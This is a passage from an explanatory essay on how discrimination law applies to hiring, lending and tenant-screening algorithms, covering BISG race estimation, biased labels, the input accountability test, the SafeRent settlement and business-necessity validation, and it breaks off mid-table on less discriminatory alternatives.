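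Lenders face a larger version of this problem. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, but federal rules generally bar lenders from asking about it for other consumer loans. Investigators therefore estimate it, often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts them for where the person lives:

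P(race given surname and area) is proportional to P(race given surname) × P(area given race)

For example, suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are black and 40% are white, and a white American is four times as likely as a black American to live in a certain area. For someone with that surname who lives there, the two possibilities have weights of 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 4, so the estimated chance that the person is black falls from 60% to 27%. The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which is only roughly true.

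Estimating applicants' race can mislead a court because errors in the estimates distort the measured disparity. Suppose a lender approves 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 black applicants, so the black approval rate is 0.67 times the white rate. An investigator assigns each person to the more likely group and gets a quarter of each group wrong, regardless of who was approved. The group recorded as black then contains 750 black and 250 white people and has an approval rate of 22.5%, compared with 27.5% for the group recorded as white. The measured ratio is 0.82, which no longer falls below the four-fifths threshold.

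Random mistakes of this kind shrink the measured gap, but BISG's mistakes are not random. It is more likely to misclassify black people who live in mostly white areas, and if these applicants have higher incomes, the lender may approve them more often. Moving them into the white group could then exaggerate the disparity. Chien and colleagues write that researchers still need to work out how to carry this uncertainty through to the final ratio. Even so, Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements relied on a version of BISG to measure whether the company's system showed the ads unevenly by race.

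An investigator should therefore report a range rather than a single ratio, and check the estimates against a sample of people whose race is known. Even a good estimate for the group does not establish any one borrower's race, which matters when a court must decide who belongs to a class of claimants.

### Using metrics to decide what to investigate

Raghavan and Kim criticise the four-fifths rule but would keep selection-rate tests, both in court and as one part of an audit. These tests need no labels, so they still reveal a gap when past managers underrated women, whereas error rates calculated from those managers' labels might not. Selection rates are also available for everyone who applied, including the people the employer rejected. And a firm that has to explain a gap has a reason to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

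This is close to the rule's original purpose, which was to help officials decide which employers to examine. A low ratio or a significant gap is a good reason to investigate. A satisfactory result is weaker evidence that no disparity exists, because small samples, pooled data and missing records can hide one. Raghavan and Kim add that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later claims, because that protection would give firms an incentive to choose data that let them pass. The hypothetical employer has both a low ratio and a significant gap, and most of that gap comes from the labels. Its engineers should first find out why 40% of the men and only 30% of the women were labelled "qualified".

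## Legal questions about the target, labels, data and inputs

In the hiring example, managers had labelled 40% of the men and 30% of the women "qualified" before anybody trained a model. The employer had also chosen what the model would predict, which past applicants it would be trained on and what information it would receive about each one. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) traces unintended discrimination to choices like these, on the principle that "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with". *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), given to the EEOC, is a plainer account with hiring examples.

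Engineers and lawyers usually ask different questions about each choice.

| Choice | Engineer's usual question | Lawyer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Can a model predict it? | May the business legitimately select people for it? |
| Labels | Are they complete? | Whose judgments do they record? |
| Data | Are there enough cases? | Who never had the chance to appear in them? |
| Inputs | Do they improve prediction? | Why should they count against this person? |

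### What the model predicts

Employers want good employees, but an algorithm can only predict something that somebody has measured. The employer might choose sales, length of service or a manager's rating. Barocas and Selbst point out that reasonable people will disagree about which measure to use, and that different measures can affect protected groups differently.

Engineers like a target that has complete records and that a model can predict well. Hours spent at the office might meet both conditions. But suppose women with children tend to do the same work in fewer hours because they have to leave on time. A model that scores people on predicted hours would then give these women lower scores, and held-out testing would show only that it predicts hours well. *Algorithmic Accountability* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example from earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and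 others.

They also describe an algorithm from the health insurer UnitedHealth that helped hospitals identify their sickest patients. It measured sickness by the cost of a patient's care. Care for Black patients had historically cost less than care for white patients with the same illnesses, so the algorithm understated how ill Black patients were. Researchers found the fault in 2019 by comparing the algorithm's output with a separate measure of illness. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed the fault. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2023), Coston, Kawakami and colleagues call a model valid only if it predicts the quantity its designers think it predicts.

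A lawyer also asks whether the business may select for that quantity. Barocas and Selbst explain that an employer's defence fails if the trait has too little to do with the job, however well the model predicts it. Bartlett and colleagues list the targets that American courts and regulators have accepted in other fields. For loans, the accepted target is creditworthiness. Landlords may consider whether an applicant can pay the rent and meet the lease terms, and whether other residents will be safe.

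Profit is a riskier target for a lender. A loan's profit depends partly on whether the borrower shops around, and people who have few banks nearby, need money quickly or expect to be refused are more likely to accept a high price. A lender using a model that predicts profit may therefore charge these borrowers more. Bartlett and colleagues argue that differences in shopping habits cannot justify a racial disparity, because courts accept differences in creditworthiness as a justification but not differences in shopping habits. In separate work, they found that online lenders charged minority homeowners higher interest rates after controlling for credit risk. This is consistent with the lenders' models targeting people who don't shop around, but doesn't prove it. Since the change to the federal credit rules, the argument matters most for mortgages and under state law.

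### Sixty capable women

Past decisions are convenient to use as labels, but a learning algorithm treats them as correct even when they were wrong. Amazon's résumé tool marked down graduates of women's colleges for this reason. Another example, from Barocas and Selbst, is an employer that has underrated disabled workers who perform as well as their colleagues.

Suppose the managers in the hiring example wrongly rated 60 capable women in the test group as "not qualified". The group then contains 360 qualified women, not 300. The labels do not identify these 60 women, so the engineers cannot tell how many of them the model passed. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 50, because only 50 of the women who passed were labeled "not qualified".

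| Figure | As reported | If the model rejected all 60 | If it passed 50 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women who are qualified | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| Qualified women who pass | 60% | 50% | 64% |
| Unqualified women who pass | 7% | 8% | 0% |
| Women who pass and are qualified, as a share of women who pass | 78% | 78% | 100% |
| Accuracy for all 2,000 people | 80.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Impact ratio | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

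The impact ratio is still reliable because it does not use the labels, but the team can no longer trust the accuracy, AUC, calibration or error rates for women. The true figures are probably closer to the middle column than to the last one, because the model learned from files that the same managers had labelled. The employer's best evidence of equal treatment was that 60% of qualified people passed in each group. That is still true only if the model passed 36 of the 60 women whom the managers had marked down.

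The correction also weakens an innocent explanation for why 30% of men but 23% of women passed the screen. A 10-point difference in qualifications had seemed to account for most of that gap, but the corrected difference is 4 points.

Held-out testing would not have revealed the mistake, because the managers had also labelled the test files, so the test measured how far the model agreed with them. Such a test can rank the worse of two models higher. Suppose the current model rejected all 60 women, and the engineers build another that passes all 60 and makes the same decisions about everyone else. Measured against the managers' labels, the new model makes 60 more mistakes, and its accuracy is 77.5%, compared with 80.5% for the old one. Measured against the women's real abilities, the new model's accuracy is 80.5% and the old one's is 77.5%. A bigger test set labelled by the same managers would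 make the estimates more precise but still rank the worse model higher.

A lawyer would ask who rated these women and by what standard. In *Albemarle Paper*, the company tried to validate its tests by comparing the scores with supervisors' rankings of their staff. The Supreme Court objected that nobody could know what the supervisors had been judging.

To check the labels, the team needs evidence that did not come from the managers. It could ask new reviewers to grade a sample of files with the names removed, or test some applicants on the work itself. Coston and colleagues warn that a second measure may share the limitations of the first. For example, if the managers marked women down for career breaks, new reviewers who also dislike career breaks will agree with them.

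### People and outcomes missing from the data

A large data set can still contain very few people from one group. An employer that refused older workers for years has few records of older people doing the job, and one that recruited only in certain places has few records of people from elsewhere. Barocas and Selbst suggest that older employees who excel may have different backgrounds from younger employees who excel. If so, the algorithm will learn mostly what distinguishes good young employees. If older people make up 5% of the test data, a model could misjudge every one of them and still be right 95% of the time, and an engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably be satisfied with it.

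Lenders also face what computer scientists call the selective labels problem, which is that they can observe repayment only for the applicants they approve. Suppose a lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of them repaid. The repayment rate among borrowers is 90%. Among all 1,000 applicants it could be as low as 54%, if none of the other 400 would have repaid, or as high as 94%, if they all would have. The engineers can hold out some of the 600 borrowers for testing, but they can't learn from that test whether the other 400 would have repaid.

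A model can also learn the wrong repayment rates from the people who did get loans. Bartlett and colleagues describe a loan officer who records each applicant's occupation and, for low-paid occupations, lends only to well-dressed applicants. Suppose 100 people in one such occupation apply, the officer lends to 20, and 19 repay. If only 56 of the other 80 would have repaid, the true repayment rate for the occupation is 75%. A model trained on these loans, with data on occupation but not dress, will estimate the rate at 95%. Occupations differ in their mix of races and sexes, so the error may also differ between those groups.

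One remedy is for the lender to approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, accepting some losses in return for the information. Bartlett and colleagues suggest estimating creditworthiness from applicants' cash flow, which does not depend on a past loan. They also cite a proposal to fill in missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. This is cheaper, but the experts may agree because they share a prejudice.

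Employers have selective labels too, since they see job performance only for the people they hired. The hypothetical employer has labels for all 2,000 applicants only because its managers judged the applications, so its labels depend on the managers' opinions.

### Height, strength and the input accountability test

Engineers normally keep an input if it improves predictions, but an input that does so on average can still lead to wrong predictions about many members of one group. Barocas and Selbst give the example of a university's reputation, which employers rely on although it may reveal little about an applicant's skills. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities less often, so employers overlook more of the capable applicants in those groups. Employers would have to pay to find out what those applicants can do, but they get the university's name for free.

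The Supreme Court considered much simpler inputs in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded far more women than men. The state argued that height and weight indicated strength. The Court replied that if the job needed strength, the state could test for strength directly.

Bartlett and colleagues turned the reasoning in *Dothard* into a statistical procedure, the input accountability test. The analyst first chooses a legitimate target, here strength, and collects the heights and measured strength of existing guards. A regression then estimates how much of each guard's height goes with strength:

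height = constant + α × strength + unexplained part

A second regression checks whether the unexplained part differs between women and men:

unexplained part = β₀ + β₁ × female

Here "female" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, so β₁ is the average difference between women and men. Height passes the test if β₁ is indistinguishable from zero; otherwise, the employer should drop it.

Suppose the first regression predicts a height of 68 inches for anyone with a strength score of 60. A man with that score who is 70 inches tall has an unexplained part of +2, and an equally strong woman who is 65 inches tall has one of −3. If the unexplained part is generally lower for women than for men, selecting by height penalises women for something other than strength.

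Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the problem with six men and six women who apply for a job that requires a strength of 60. All the men meet a height requirement and all the women fail it, but two of the men are too weak for the job and two of the women are strong enough. A perfect strength exam would pass four men and two women. The remaining disparity comes entirely from differences in strength, so the exam would satisfy the test. An imperfect measure can also satisfy it, provided its errors do not fall more heavily on one sex.

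They then simulated a prison with 800 guards, 256 of them women, and a minimum height requirement of 5 feet 10 inches. Height failed the test because women were still about 35 percentage points less likely than men to meet the requirement after the first regression accounted for strength. A measurement of muscle mass passed because the difference was only about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been due to chance.

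When an input fails, Bartlett and colleagues recommend removing it rather than applying a statistical correction. The usual correction adds sex to the model, which risks disparate treatment. Removing the input may make predictions less accurate, but it gives the employer a reason to look for a better measure of strength.

The test is an academic proposal, and it would require more than *Dothard* did. Alabama had offered no evidence that its height and weight limits were related to the strength the job required, so the Court did not have to decide whether an employer could defend an input that predicts strength but is biased against women. Barocas and Selbst expect the law to be more lenient towards inputs that predict job performance.

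### When the target is missing or wrong

The input accountability test uses the same target data that the engineers used to train the model, so any faults in the data also affect the test. If the prison has never measured anyone's strength, it cannot run the first regression. If it has measured only its own guards, the result may not hold for applicants, because the prison selected the guards.

A biased target is more dangerous because the test still produces a result. If the hiring employer tests career breaks against labels from managers who marked women down for taking breaks, the first regression will include that penalty in the legitimate link between breaks and qualifications. The second regression may then detect little, and career breaks could pass the test because of the managers' bias.

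The same two regressions can sometimes expose such bias if the analyst has another measure of the target. In another simulation, Bartlett and colleagues supposed that the prison had no strength scores, only performance ratings from managers who underrated women. They regressed the ratings on muscle mass and found that women's ratings were about 8.9 points lower than men's, relative to what their muscle mass predicted.

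They are too lenient when they write that the second measure may be noisy (subject to random error) so long as it is unbiased. Because a low reading may be partly due to random error, a regression on a noisy measure predicts a rating closer to the overall average. The simulated women are weaker than the men on average, so the predictions for them are too high, and fair ratings look unfairly low. With the simulation's settings, the regression would show women about 1.3 points below men even if the ratings were completely fair. The 8.9-point gap is much larger, but an analyst who found a gap of 1 or 2 points could not conclude that the managers were biased.

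Very large samples also cause false alarms. When Bartlett and colleagues simulated 2 million guards, muscle mass, which they had designed to be unbiased, failed the test because of a difference of 0.13 percentage points. They suggest also calculating the probability that the input puts a randomly chosen woman at a disadvantage compared with a randomly chosen man. In this simulation, it was about 50%, which is what chance would give.

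Machine-learning models add a practical difficulty because they combine many inputs in ways that are hard to separate. Talia Gillis and Jann Spiess showed that an algorithm may pick different inputs each time it trains on a different sample of the same data. They propose examining the model's results instead. Bartlett and colleagues correctly reply that the finished model uses a fixed set of inputs, which an analyst can test. But testing inputs one at a time can miss a combination that reveals someone's sex. Bartlett and colleagues suggest repeating the test on mathematical functions of several inputs to catch such combinations, but they only sketch this method.

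An input can pass the test even if the requirement it measures is unjustified. If guards need a strength of 60 but the prison requires 80, a perfectly accurate strength exam will pass the test and still turn away women who could do the job.

### SafeRent and housing vouchers

A tenant-screening case raised several of these questions. In spring 2021 Mary Louis, a black woman, hoped to move into an apartment in Massachusetts. According to Fortune (2024), she was told by email that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. The service used an algorithm from SafeRent Solutions, which scores rental applicants for landlords. Louis sued in 2022 on behalf of a class of applicants, and the court later appointed Monica Douglas as a second representative.

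The case concerned applicants with housing vouchers, which are public subsidies for people on low incomes. According to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, a voucher pays on average more than 73% of the rent, directly to the landlord. The plaintiffs alleged that the SafeRent Score gave vouchers no weight and that landlords could not adjust the score. If rent were $2,000, a tenant whose voucher covered 73% would pay $540 herself. If the allegation is right, she would get the same score as someone with the same history who had to pay the full $2,000.

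The plaintiffs' lawyers also objected to the use of credit history. Shennan Kavanagh of the National Consumer Law Center, which also represented the plaintiffs, argued that such data had been tested only as a predictor of whether people repay credit. In a statement quoted in TechYes' *Ai landlord tool saferent low income tenants discrimination settlement* (2024), she said there was "no evidence such data is predictive of tenants paying rent".

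Her objection applies to any score that feeds another score. A credit score has its own target, repayment of debts, and its data leave out some people, such as those who have never borrowed. Both affect any tenant score that uses it as an input. Engineers might find that credit scores improve their predictions for tenants as a whole, since most tenants pay all their own rent. A lawyer would ask why an old credit-card debt should count so heavily against someone whose landlord receives most of the rent from a public body.

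The input accountability test could help with part of this. An analyst could regress credit scores on tenants' records of paying rent and then check whether the unexplained part differed by race. However, those records would exist only for people whom landlords had accepted. The test also examines only the inputs a model has, so it would not address the plaintiffs' main complaint, which was about a missing input.

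In July 2023 the court denied SafeRent's request to dismiss the claims under the Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts discrimination law, according to Cohen Milstein. Massachusetts forbids discrimination against people for receiving housing subsidies, while federal law has no general ban, so the settlement covered an income-based class as well as a race-based one. Cohen Milstein's *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) defines the race-based class as black and Hispanic voucher users who were "denied housing in Massachusetts because of their SafeRent Score" after 25 May 2020.

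Judge Angel Kelley approved the settlement on 20 November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million, including $1.75 million for a class fund, according to Jurimatic's *Mary Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC, et al*. The company admitted no fault. It maintains that its scores comply with the law and said litigation is "time-consuming and expensive".

For five years, the agreement also bars SafeRent's reports on voucher holders from including a SafeRent Score, or a recommendation to accept or decline that relies on a screening score. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) adds that landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant does not currently receive a voucher. Landlords must instead assess voucher holders on their full record, and SafeRent agreed to train landlords on the changes. After the five years, an independent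 organisation acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new screening score before SafeRent introduces it.

Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the score had an unlawful disparate impact or how well it predicted rent payment. The settlement removed voucher holders from the scoring system but did not require SafeRent to build a score that counts vouchers. A landlord who reads an applicant's full record will still see her credit history and may give it as much weight as the algorithm did.

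## Predictive accuracy and business necessity

No court decided how well the SafeRent Score predicted rent payment, so the case did not settle whether proof of prediction would have been a defence. Under Title VII, if a rejected woman proves a disparate impact, the employer must show that the screen is "job related for the position in question". The manager in the hiring example assumed that proof of prediction would be enough, because his engineers had found their model right 80.5% of the time. That figure measures agreement with a set of labels, and the employer would still have to connect those labels to the job.

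### Two meanings of "validation"

When engineers say they have validated a model, they usually mean that they tested it on held-out data. Employment lawyers took the word from personnel psychologists, who use it to mean that they have evidence that a selection procedure measures something the job requires. A model could pass the engineers' test by perfectly predicting which applicants a manager will like, even if no one had examined what the job requires.

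A vendor that advertises a model as "validated on 50,000 candidates" could be claiming either predictive accuracy or business necessity. The 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* do not accept a test's reputation, sales literature, testimonials or popularity in place of evidence. They let an employer rely on a vendor's study if the employer's own staff do substantially the same work as the people in the study, but the employer remains responsible for the result.

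The EEOC is moving to rescind the Guidelines, but they remain the fullest official account of how to validate a hiring procedure that has an adverse impact. They describe three kinds of evidence.

| Kind of validity | What the employer shows | Simple example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores go with measured performance in the job | Drivers who score higher on a test have fewer accidents |
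| Content | The test is a representative sample of the work | A typist takes a typing test |
| Construct | The test measures a trait, and the trait matters in the job | A prison tests guards for strength |

Content validity suits few machine-learning models. A model that grades a sample of real programming work might qualify, but one that combines education, work history and test answers does not sample the job's work. The agencies also ruled out content validity for traits such as intelligence, personality and leadership. For construct validity, the employer must define the trait, show that the procedure measures it, and show that the trait is related to performance on important parts of the work. This normally requires a criterion-related study as well, and the agencies called the effort "extensive and arduous". Most employers that use a model will therefore need criterion-related evidence.

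Such a study starts with a job analysis, which examines what people in the job do and which tasks matter most. The analysis determines what counts as good performance. Under the Guidelines, an employer can skip the full analysis for a few measures, such as error rate, absenteeism or length of service, if it shows they are important in its own setting. Supervisors' ratings need more care because supervisors may be biased. The employer must also keep the selection scores from influencing the ratings. A supervisor who knows that the model ranked an employee highly may rate that employee highly too, and the model will then seem to have predicted the employee's success.

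The two kinds of validation overlap in one respect. The agencies warned that weights chosen to fit one sample make a procedure look better than it is, and they recommended using a large sample or cross-validation, which means checking the result on other cases. Held-out testing does the same check, so engineers who have done it properly have already completed one part of the psychologists' validity study.

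### *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a study that had found real correlations between employees' test scores and their supervisors' rankings. A paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, used two general ability tests, the Beta and the Wonderlic, to decide who could enter its skilled lines of work. Black employees sued. Shortly before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study that plant officials carried out without him. It covered 105 employees, four of them black, in ten groups of jobs. Two supervisors ranked each employee against his co-workers without knowing the test scores, and the psychologist correlated the rankings with the scores.

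The trial court accepted the study. The Supreme Court compared it with the EEOC's guidelines of the time, which preceded the 1978 text, and found several defects:

- **Patchy results.** Beta scores went with the rankings in only three of eight lines of work. The Wonderlic had two forms that were supposed to be interchangeable, but in four groups only one of them showed a significant correlation.
- **No job analysis.** The company had grouped jobs by their closeness on the promotion ladder. It had not examined the skills they needed, so it could not show that a result for one job applied to another.
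- **Vague rankings.** Nobody knew what the supervisors had been judging.
- **The wrong jobs.** Most of the jobs were near the top of the ladder, while the tests controlled entry at the bottom.
- **The wrong people.** The study covered experienced and almost entirely white workers. Applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white.

The Court sent the case back and left open whether the company could keep using the tests provisionally while it prepared a better study.

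A data scientist would recognise some of these defects. With about ten people in a group, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the patchy results may reflect the small groups more than the tests. Engineers also know not to test a model on people unlike those it will score. But more data of the same kind would not have made the rankings less vague or shown what the jobs required.

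### From accuracy to justification

The manager's conclusion that an accurate model is justified depends on four premises:

1. The model predicts the target.
2. The target represents the job.
3. The prediction is strong enough to matter.
4. The cut-off suits the job.

The engineers have good evidence that the model predicts its target. The psychologist in *Albemarle* used the phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no facts and runs from −1 to 1. For the hiring model it compares the correct decisions (420 qualified people passed, 1,190 unqualified people rejected) with the mistakes:

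phi = (420 × 1,190 − 110 × 280) ÷ √(530 × 1,470 × 700 × 1,300) ≈ 0.56

The correlation is about 0.53 for men and 0.58 for women, so the model predicts the label within each sex. With 2,000 people, chance could not plausibly produce correlations this large.

The argument does not show that the target is related to the job. Managers decided who was "qualified" by reading applications, and nobody recorded how any of these people later performed. The model's accuracy therefore measures how well it reproduces the managers' judgements, which is not criterion-related evidence under the Guidelines. The employer could answer that experienced managers can recognise good applicants. That may be right, but the employer would have to show that their judgements predict performance, which requires a study of the job that it has not done. The managers may also have underrated women, in which case the model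 does too.

Suppose, however, that the labels are sound. The next problem is how strong a prediction has to be. The Guidelines generally treat a procedure as related to performance if the correlation is significant at the 5% level, but that threshold falls as the sample grows:

smallest significant correlation ≈ 1.96 ÷ √(number of people)

For 2,000 people it is about 0.04. If half the applicants passed and half were qualified, a correlation of 0.04 would mean that 52% of those who passed were qualified, compared with 48% of those who failed. Few people would consider a procedure with such a small difference a business necessity. The agencies anticipated this problem and promised to closely review any procedure with a low correlation, a large sample and a large adverse impact, but they set no minimum correlation. The hiring model would satisfy such a review if its labels were right, because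 79% of the people it passes are labeled "qualified", compared with 19% of those it rejects.

Strong predictive accuracy does not justify every cut-off. Under the Guidelines, a cut-off should normally match the proficiency that an employer expects of its existing workforce, and evidence that supports a pass mark may not justify ranking people by score. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court set a stricter standard, holding that a cut-off had to reflect the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. Philadelphia's transit authority had required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, a test that far more women than men failed. The authority won in 2002 with evidence that 70% to 90% of those who passed the run met its job standards, compared with 5% to 20% of those who failed.

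In the hiring example, 700 people are labelled "qualified" and the model passes 530. If recruiters have time for only 530 interviews, the employer has a reason for passing that number. But if the engineers picked the cut-off because it produced the highest accuracy, they were balancing two kinds of mistake and did not ask how good an employee has to be.

### The case for correlation

Some hold that a reliable correlation with a legitimate outcome is enough to show business necessity. The Guidelines support this view because they do not require a criterion-related study to explain why scores predict performance. So does *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the Supreme Court accepted a verbal test for police recruits because it predicted their results in training, although nobody had shown that it predicted their work as officers. Supporters also argue that few employers could explain why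 a degree or a good interview predicts success, so it seems odd to demand more of a model with better evidence.

The US housing department nearly wrote this view into law. Under its August 2019 proposal, a landlord or lender facing a disparate-impact claim over a model would have had three defences. It could show that no input was a close substitute for a protected characteristic and that the model predicted credit risk or a similar valid objective. It could show that a recognised outside company made the model and that it used the model as intended. Or it could have a neutral expert confirm that the model was statistically sound and free of close substitutes. None of these defences would have required the landlord or lender to explain why the inputs predicted risk.

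The final rule of September 2020 dropped the three defences but added a general one for policies that predict an outcome. The department gave the example of a lender accused of setting too strict a standard for a protected group. If the standard was too strict, members of that group who got loans should default less often than other borrowers. If they default just as often, the lender has a defence. The hiring screen looks acceptable by the same reasoning, because 80% of the men and 78% of the women who passed were labelled "qualified".

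That comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses the average of everyone who passed, while a complaint about the standard concerns people near the cut-off. If the men include more outstanding candidates, those candidates raise the men's average, so women could face a higher bar than men and still have the lower average. The defence never took effect, because a federal court in Massachusetts suspended the rule in October 2020, the day before it was due to start. In 2023 the department restored its earlier regulation, which it now proposes to repeal.

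### Grimmelmann and Westreich's fictional court

The other side wants the employer to explain why the model works. Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, make the case as a mock court opinion set in the city of talking animals from the film *Zootopia*. The police department trains a model on its personnel files, after deleting each officer's species, to predict a respected index of job performance. It then hires almost nobody but carnivores. Four officers represent the data:

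| Officer | Diet | Actual performance | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The officers who score 100 average 100 in performance, and those who score 150 average 150. The scores are therefore right on average, and their correlation with performance is about 0.45, but the only information they contain is whether an officer eats meat. With the department's cut-off of 120, the model would select Bert and reject Charles, who is the better officer.

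In the fictional case, the appeals court accepts the correlation as a business necessity and tells the herbivores to propose a better algorithm. The supreme court reverses, holding that the department must show that the scores explain performance, because otherwise the model may be inferring species and predicting performance from that. The department could identify the inputs with the most weight and give evidence of how they affect police work. A taste for fast music, for instance, might motivate officers to exercise, which would help them catch criminals. If the department keeps its model secret, it cannot use the model's accuracy as a defence.

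Grimmelmann and Westreich put this burden on the employer because it has the data and can study the model, while applicants cannot. They draw support from the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring (since withdrawn), which accepted a variable if it predicted loan performance and had "an understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness.

The hiring model passes one test that the police model fails. A model that had learned nothing but sex would treat all women alike, whereas this one lets through 60% of the women labelled "qualified" and 7% of the others. Engineers can easily make this comparison, and it rules out the extreme case in the fable, but the model could still rank women sensibly among themselves while lowering every woman's score.

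Whatever the answer to this debate, an explanation also helps an employer judge whether a correlation will last. *“Big Data” and the Risk of Employment Discrimination* (King and Mrkonich, 2016) describes a recruiting company that found that good programmers tended to visit a particular Japanese comics site. Visiting the site does not make anyone a better programmer, so the pattern may vanish when programmers move to another site. By contrast, speed makes a football player better, so a team that tests for it can expect the relationship to last. King and Mrkonich, who represent employers, warn that business necessity protects models built on criteria that merely correlate with performance only as far as courts accept such criteria.

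Current federal law supports relying on correlation more strongly than it supports the fictional opinion's demand for an explanation. The opinion is not binding, and its demand is weakened by the fact that people can invent a plausible explanation for almost any pattern. But the correlations the law accepts are with performance in the job or in relevant training, and it is not clear that it would also accept a correlation with managers' opinions of application forms.

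### The Justice Department's presumption

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took a position that would spare most employers from proving even a correlation. The Office presumes that selection procedures are job-related and would hold employers liable only for those with "no plausible job-relatedness". It objects to the Guidelines' validation rules partly because they require so much documentation, counting 34 "essential" items for a criterion-related study, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity. It argues that employers daunted by such a study will balance their hiring by race instead. Justice Blackmun had expressed a similar fear in *Albemarle*, although he agreed that the company's study was inadequate.

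The complaint about paperwork has some merit for a small firm, but less for a company with a data science team. The items the Office quotes include a description of how the data were collected, averages and measures of spread, and any statistical adjustments, which competent engineers record anyway.

The presumption is harder to reconcile with Title VII. It largely removes the employer's burden of proof, and it covers every position at once, although the statute requires the employer to justify a practice for "the position in question". When Congress amended the law in 1991, it said it meant to codify the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and other Supreme Court decisions before *Wards Cove*. In one of those decisions, *Albemarle*, the Court refused to accept a company's two general ability tests even though the company had commissioned a study. Even in *Wards Cove*, which Congress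 considered too generous to employers, the Court said that a "mere insubstantial justification" would not be enough.

The Office's best support is *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing case in which the Supreme Court said that developers must have leeway to explain the valid interests behind their policies. The Court compared this to business necessity in employment. But an employer with that leeway must still explain what valid interest its policy serves.

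The U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) stressed that federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed hiring procedures, according to the law firm NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. For private employers, who can still face private and state claims, National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) recommends documenting the business reasons for their practices.

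### Justification in Europe

The European proportionality test, which the Court of Justice applied to employers in *Bilka* (1986), requires means that are appropriate and necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. A good validity study would help prove that a hiring model is appropriate, but not that it is necessary, because a less harmful method might meet the same need.

In *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2012), the UK Supreme Court considered a police body's rule that legal advisers needed a law degree to reach its top grade. The rule disadvantaged an adviser who was too close to retirement to get a degree in time. Lady Hale explained that a requirement can be an appropriate way to achieve an aim and still go further than is reasonably necessary. The court sent the case back for the tribunal to examine whether the rule was appropriate and whether it was reasonably necessary.

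An employer's aim in using an automated screen may itself be hard to justify. Many employers buy one mainly to save recruiters' time, and the Court of Justice has held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. The Office of Legal Counsel, by contrast, would accept a practice that is merely "convenient".

European law also has a precedent that resembles Grimmelmann and Westreich's rule. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid women less than men on average under a system of individual supplements that nobody outside management could understand. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a relatively large group, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The employer could justify rewarding training, for example, by showing that it mattered for the employee's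 specific tasks. The case concerned pay, but a woman rejected by an opaque model would have good reason to cite it.

### Evidence from the job

To use its accuracy result as a legal justification, the hypothetical employer needs evidence of how well people do the job. It could start with a job analysis, then score every applicant in one hiring round but keep the scores from the people making the hiring decisions. Six months later, supervisors who have never seen the scores would rate the new employees on the important duties identified in the job analysis. Suppose the employer hires 200 people this way.

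| Model's decision | Does the job well enough | Does not | Share who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have passed (80) | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Would have rejected (120) | 60 | 60 | 50% |

The model is now right about 120 of 200 people, or 60%, and phi falls from 0.56 to 0.25. This is still much better evidence of business necessity than the 80.5% accuracy, because the predictions now correlate with performance on the job itself. A correlation this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 studies, and using the screen would raise the share of satisfactory employees from 60% to 75%. An engineer might still be disappointed, since a rule that passed everyone would also be right 60% of the time.

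The same table weakens the case for the cut-off, because half of the people below it can do the job. In *Lanning*, that share was at most 20%. The employer would have to lower the cut-off or show why it needs more than satisfactory work. It should also repeat the comparison separately for men and women, to check whether women who score below the cut-off perform better than men with the same scores.

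Few employers will hire 200 people without using their preferred screen, and the Guidelines do not require anyone to hire people for a study. Employers usually score current employees instead and compare the scores with their performance, as Albemarle did. This is quicker, but the employer learns nothing about the applicants its managers rejected. If those managers hired only applicants with strong files, the scores will also vary little among employees, and a useful model may show almost no correlation with performance.

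## Model selection and less discriminatory alternatives

An employer that proves business necessity can still lose at the third step if the rejected woman shows that another practice would have served the employer's aims with a smaller disparity. In the hiring example, the engineers compared many versions of the model and kept the most accurate, but nobody checked whether a version that was nearly as accurate would have passed more women. Their comparison therefore did not establish, as the manager believed, that no such practice existed.

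Suppose the engineers find a less discriminatory alternative among the versions they discarded. Model A is the screen the employer uses now, and Model B is the alternative.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
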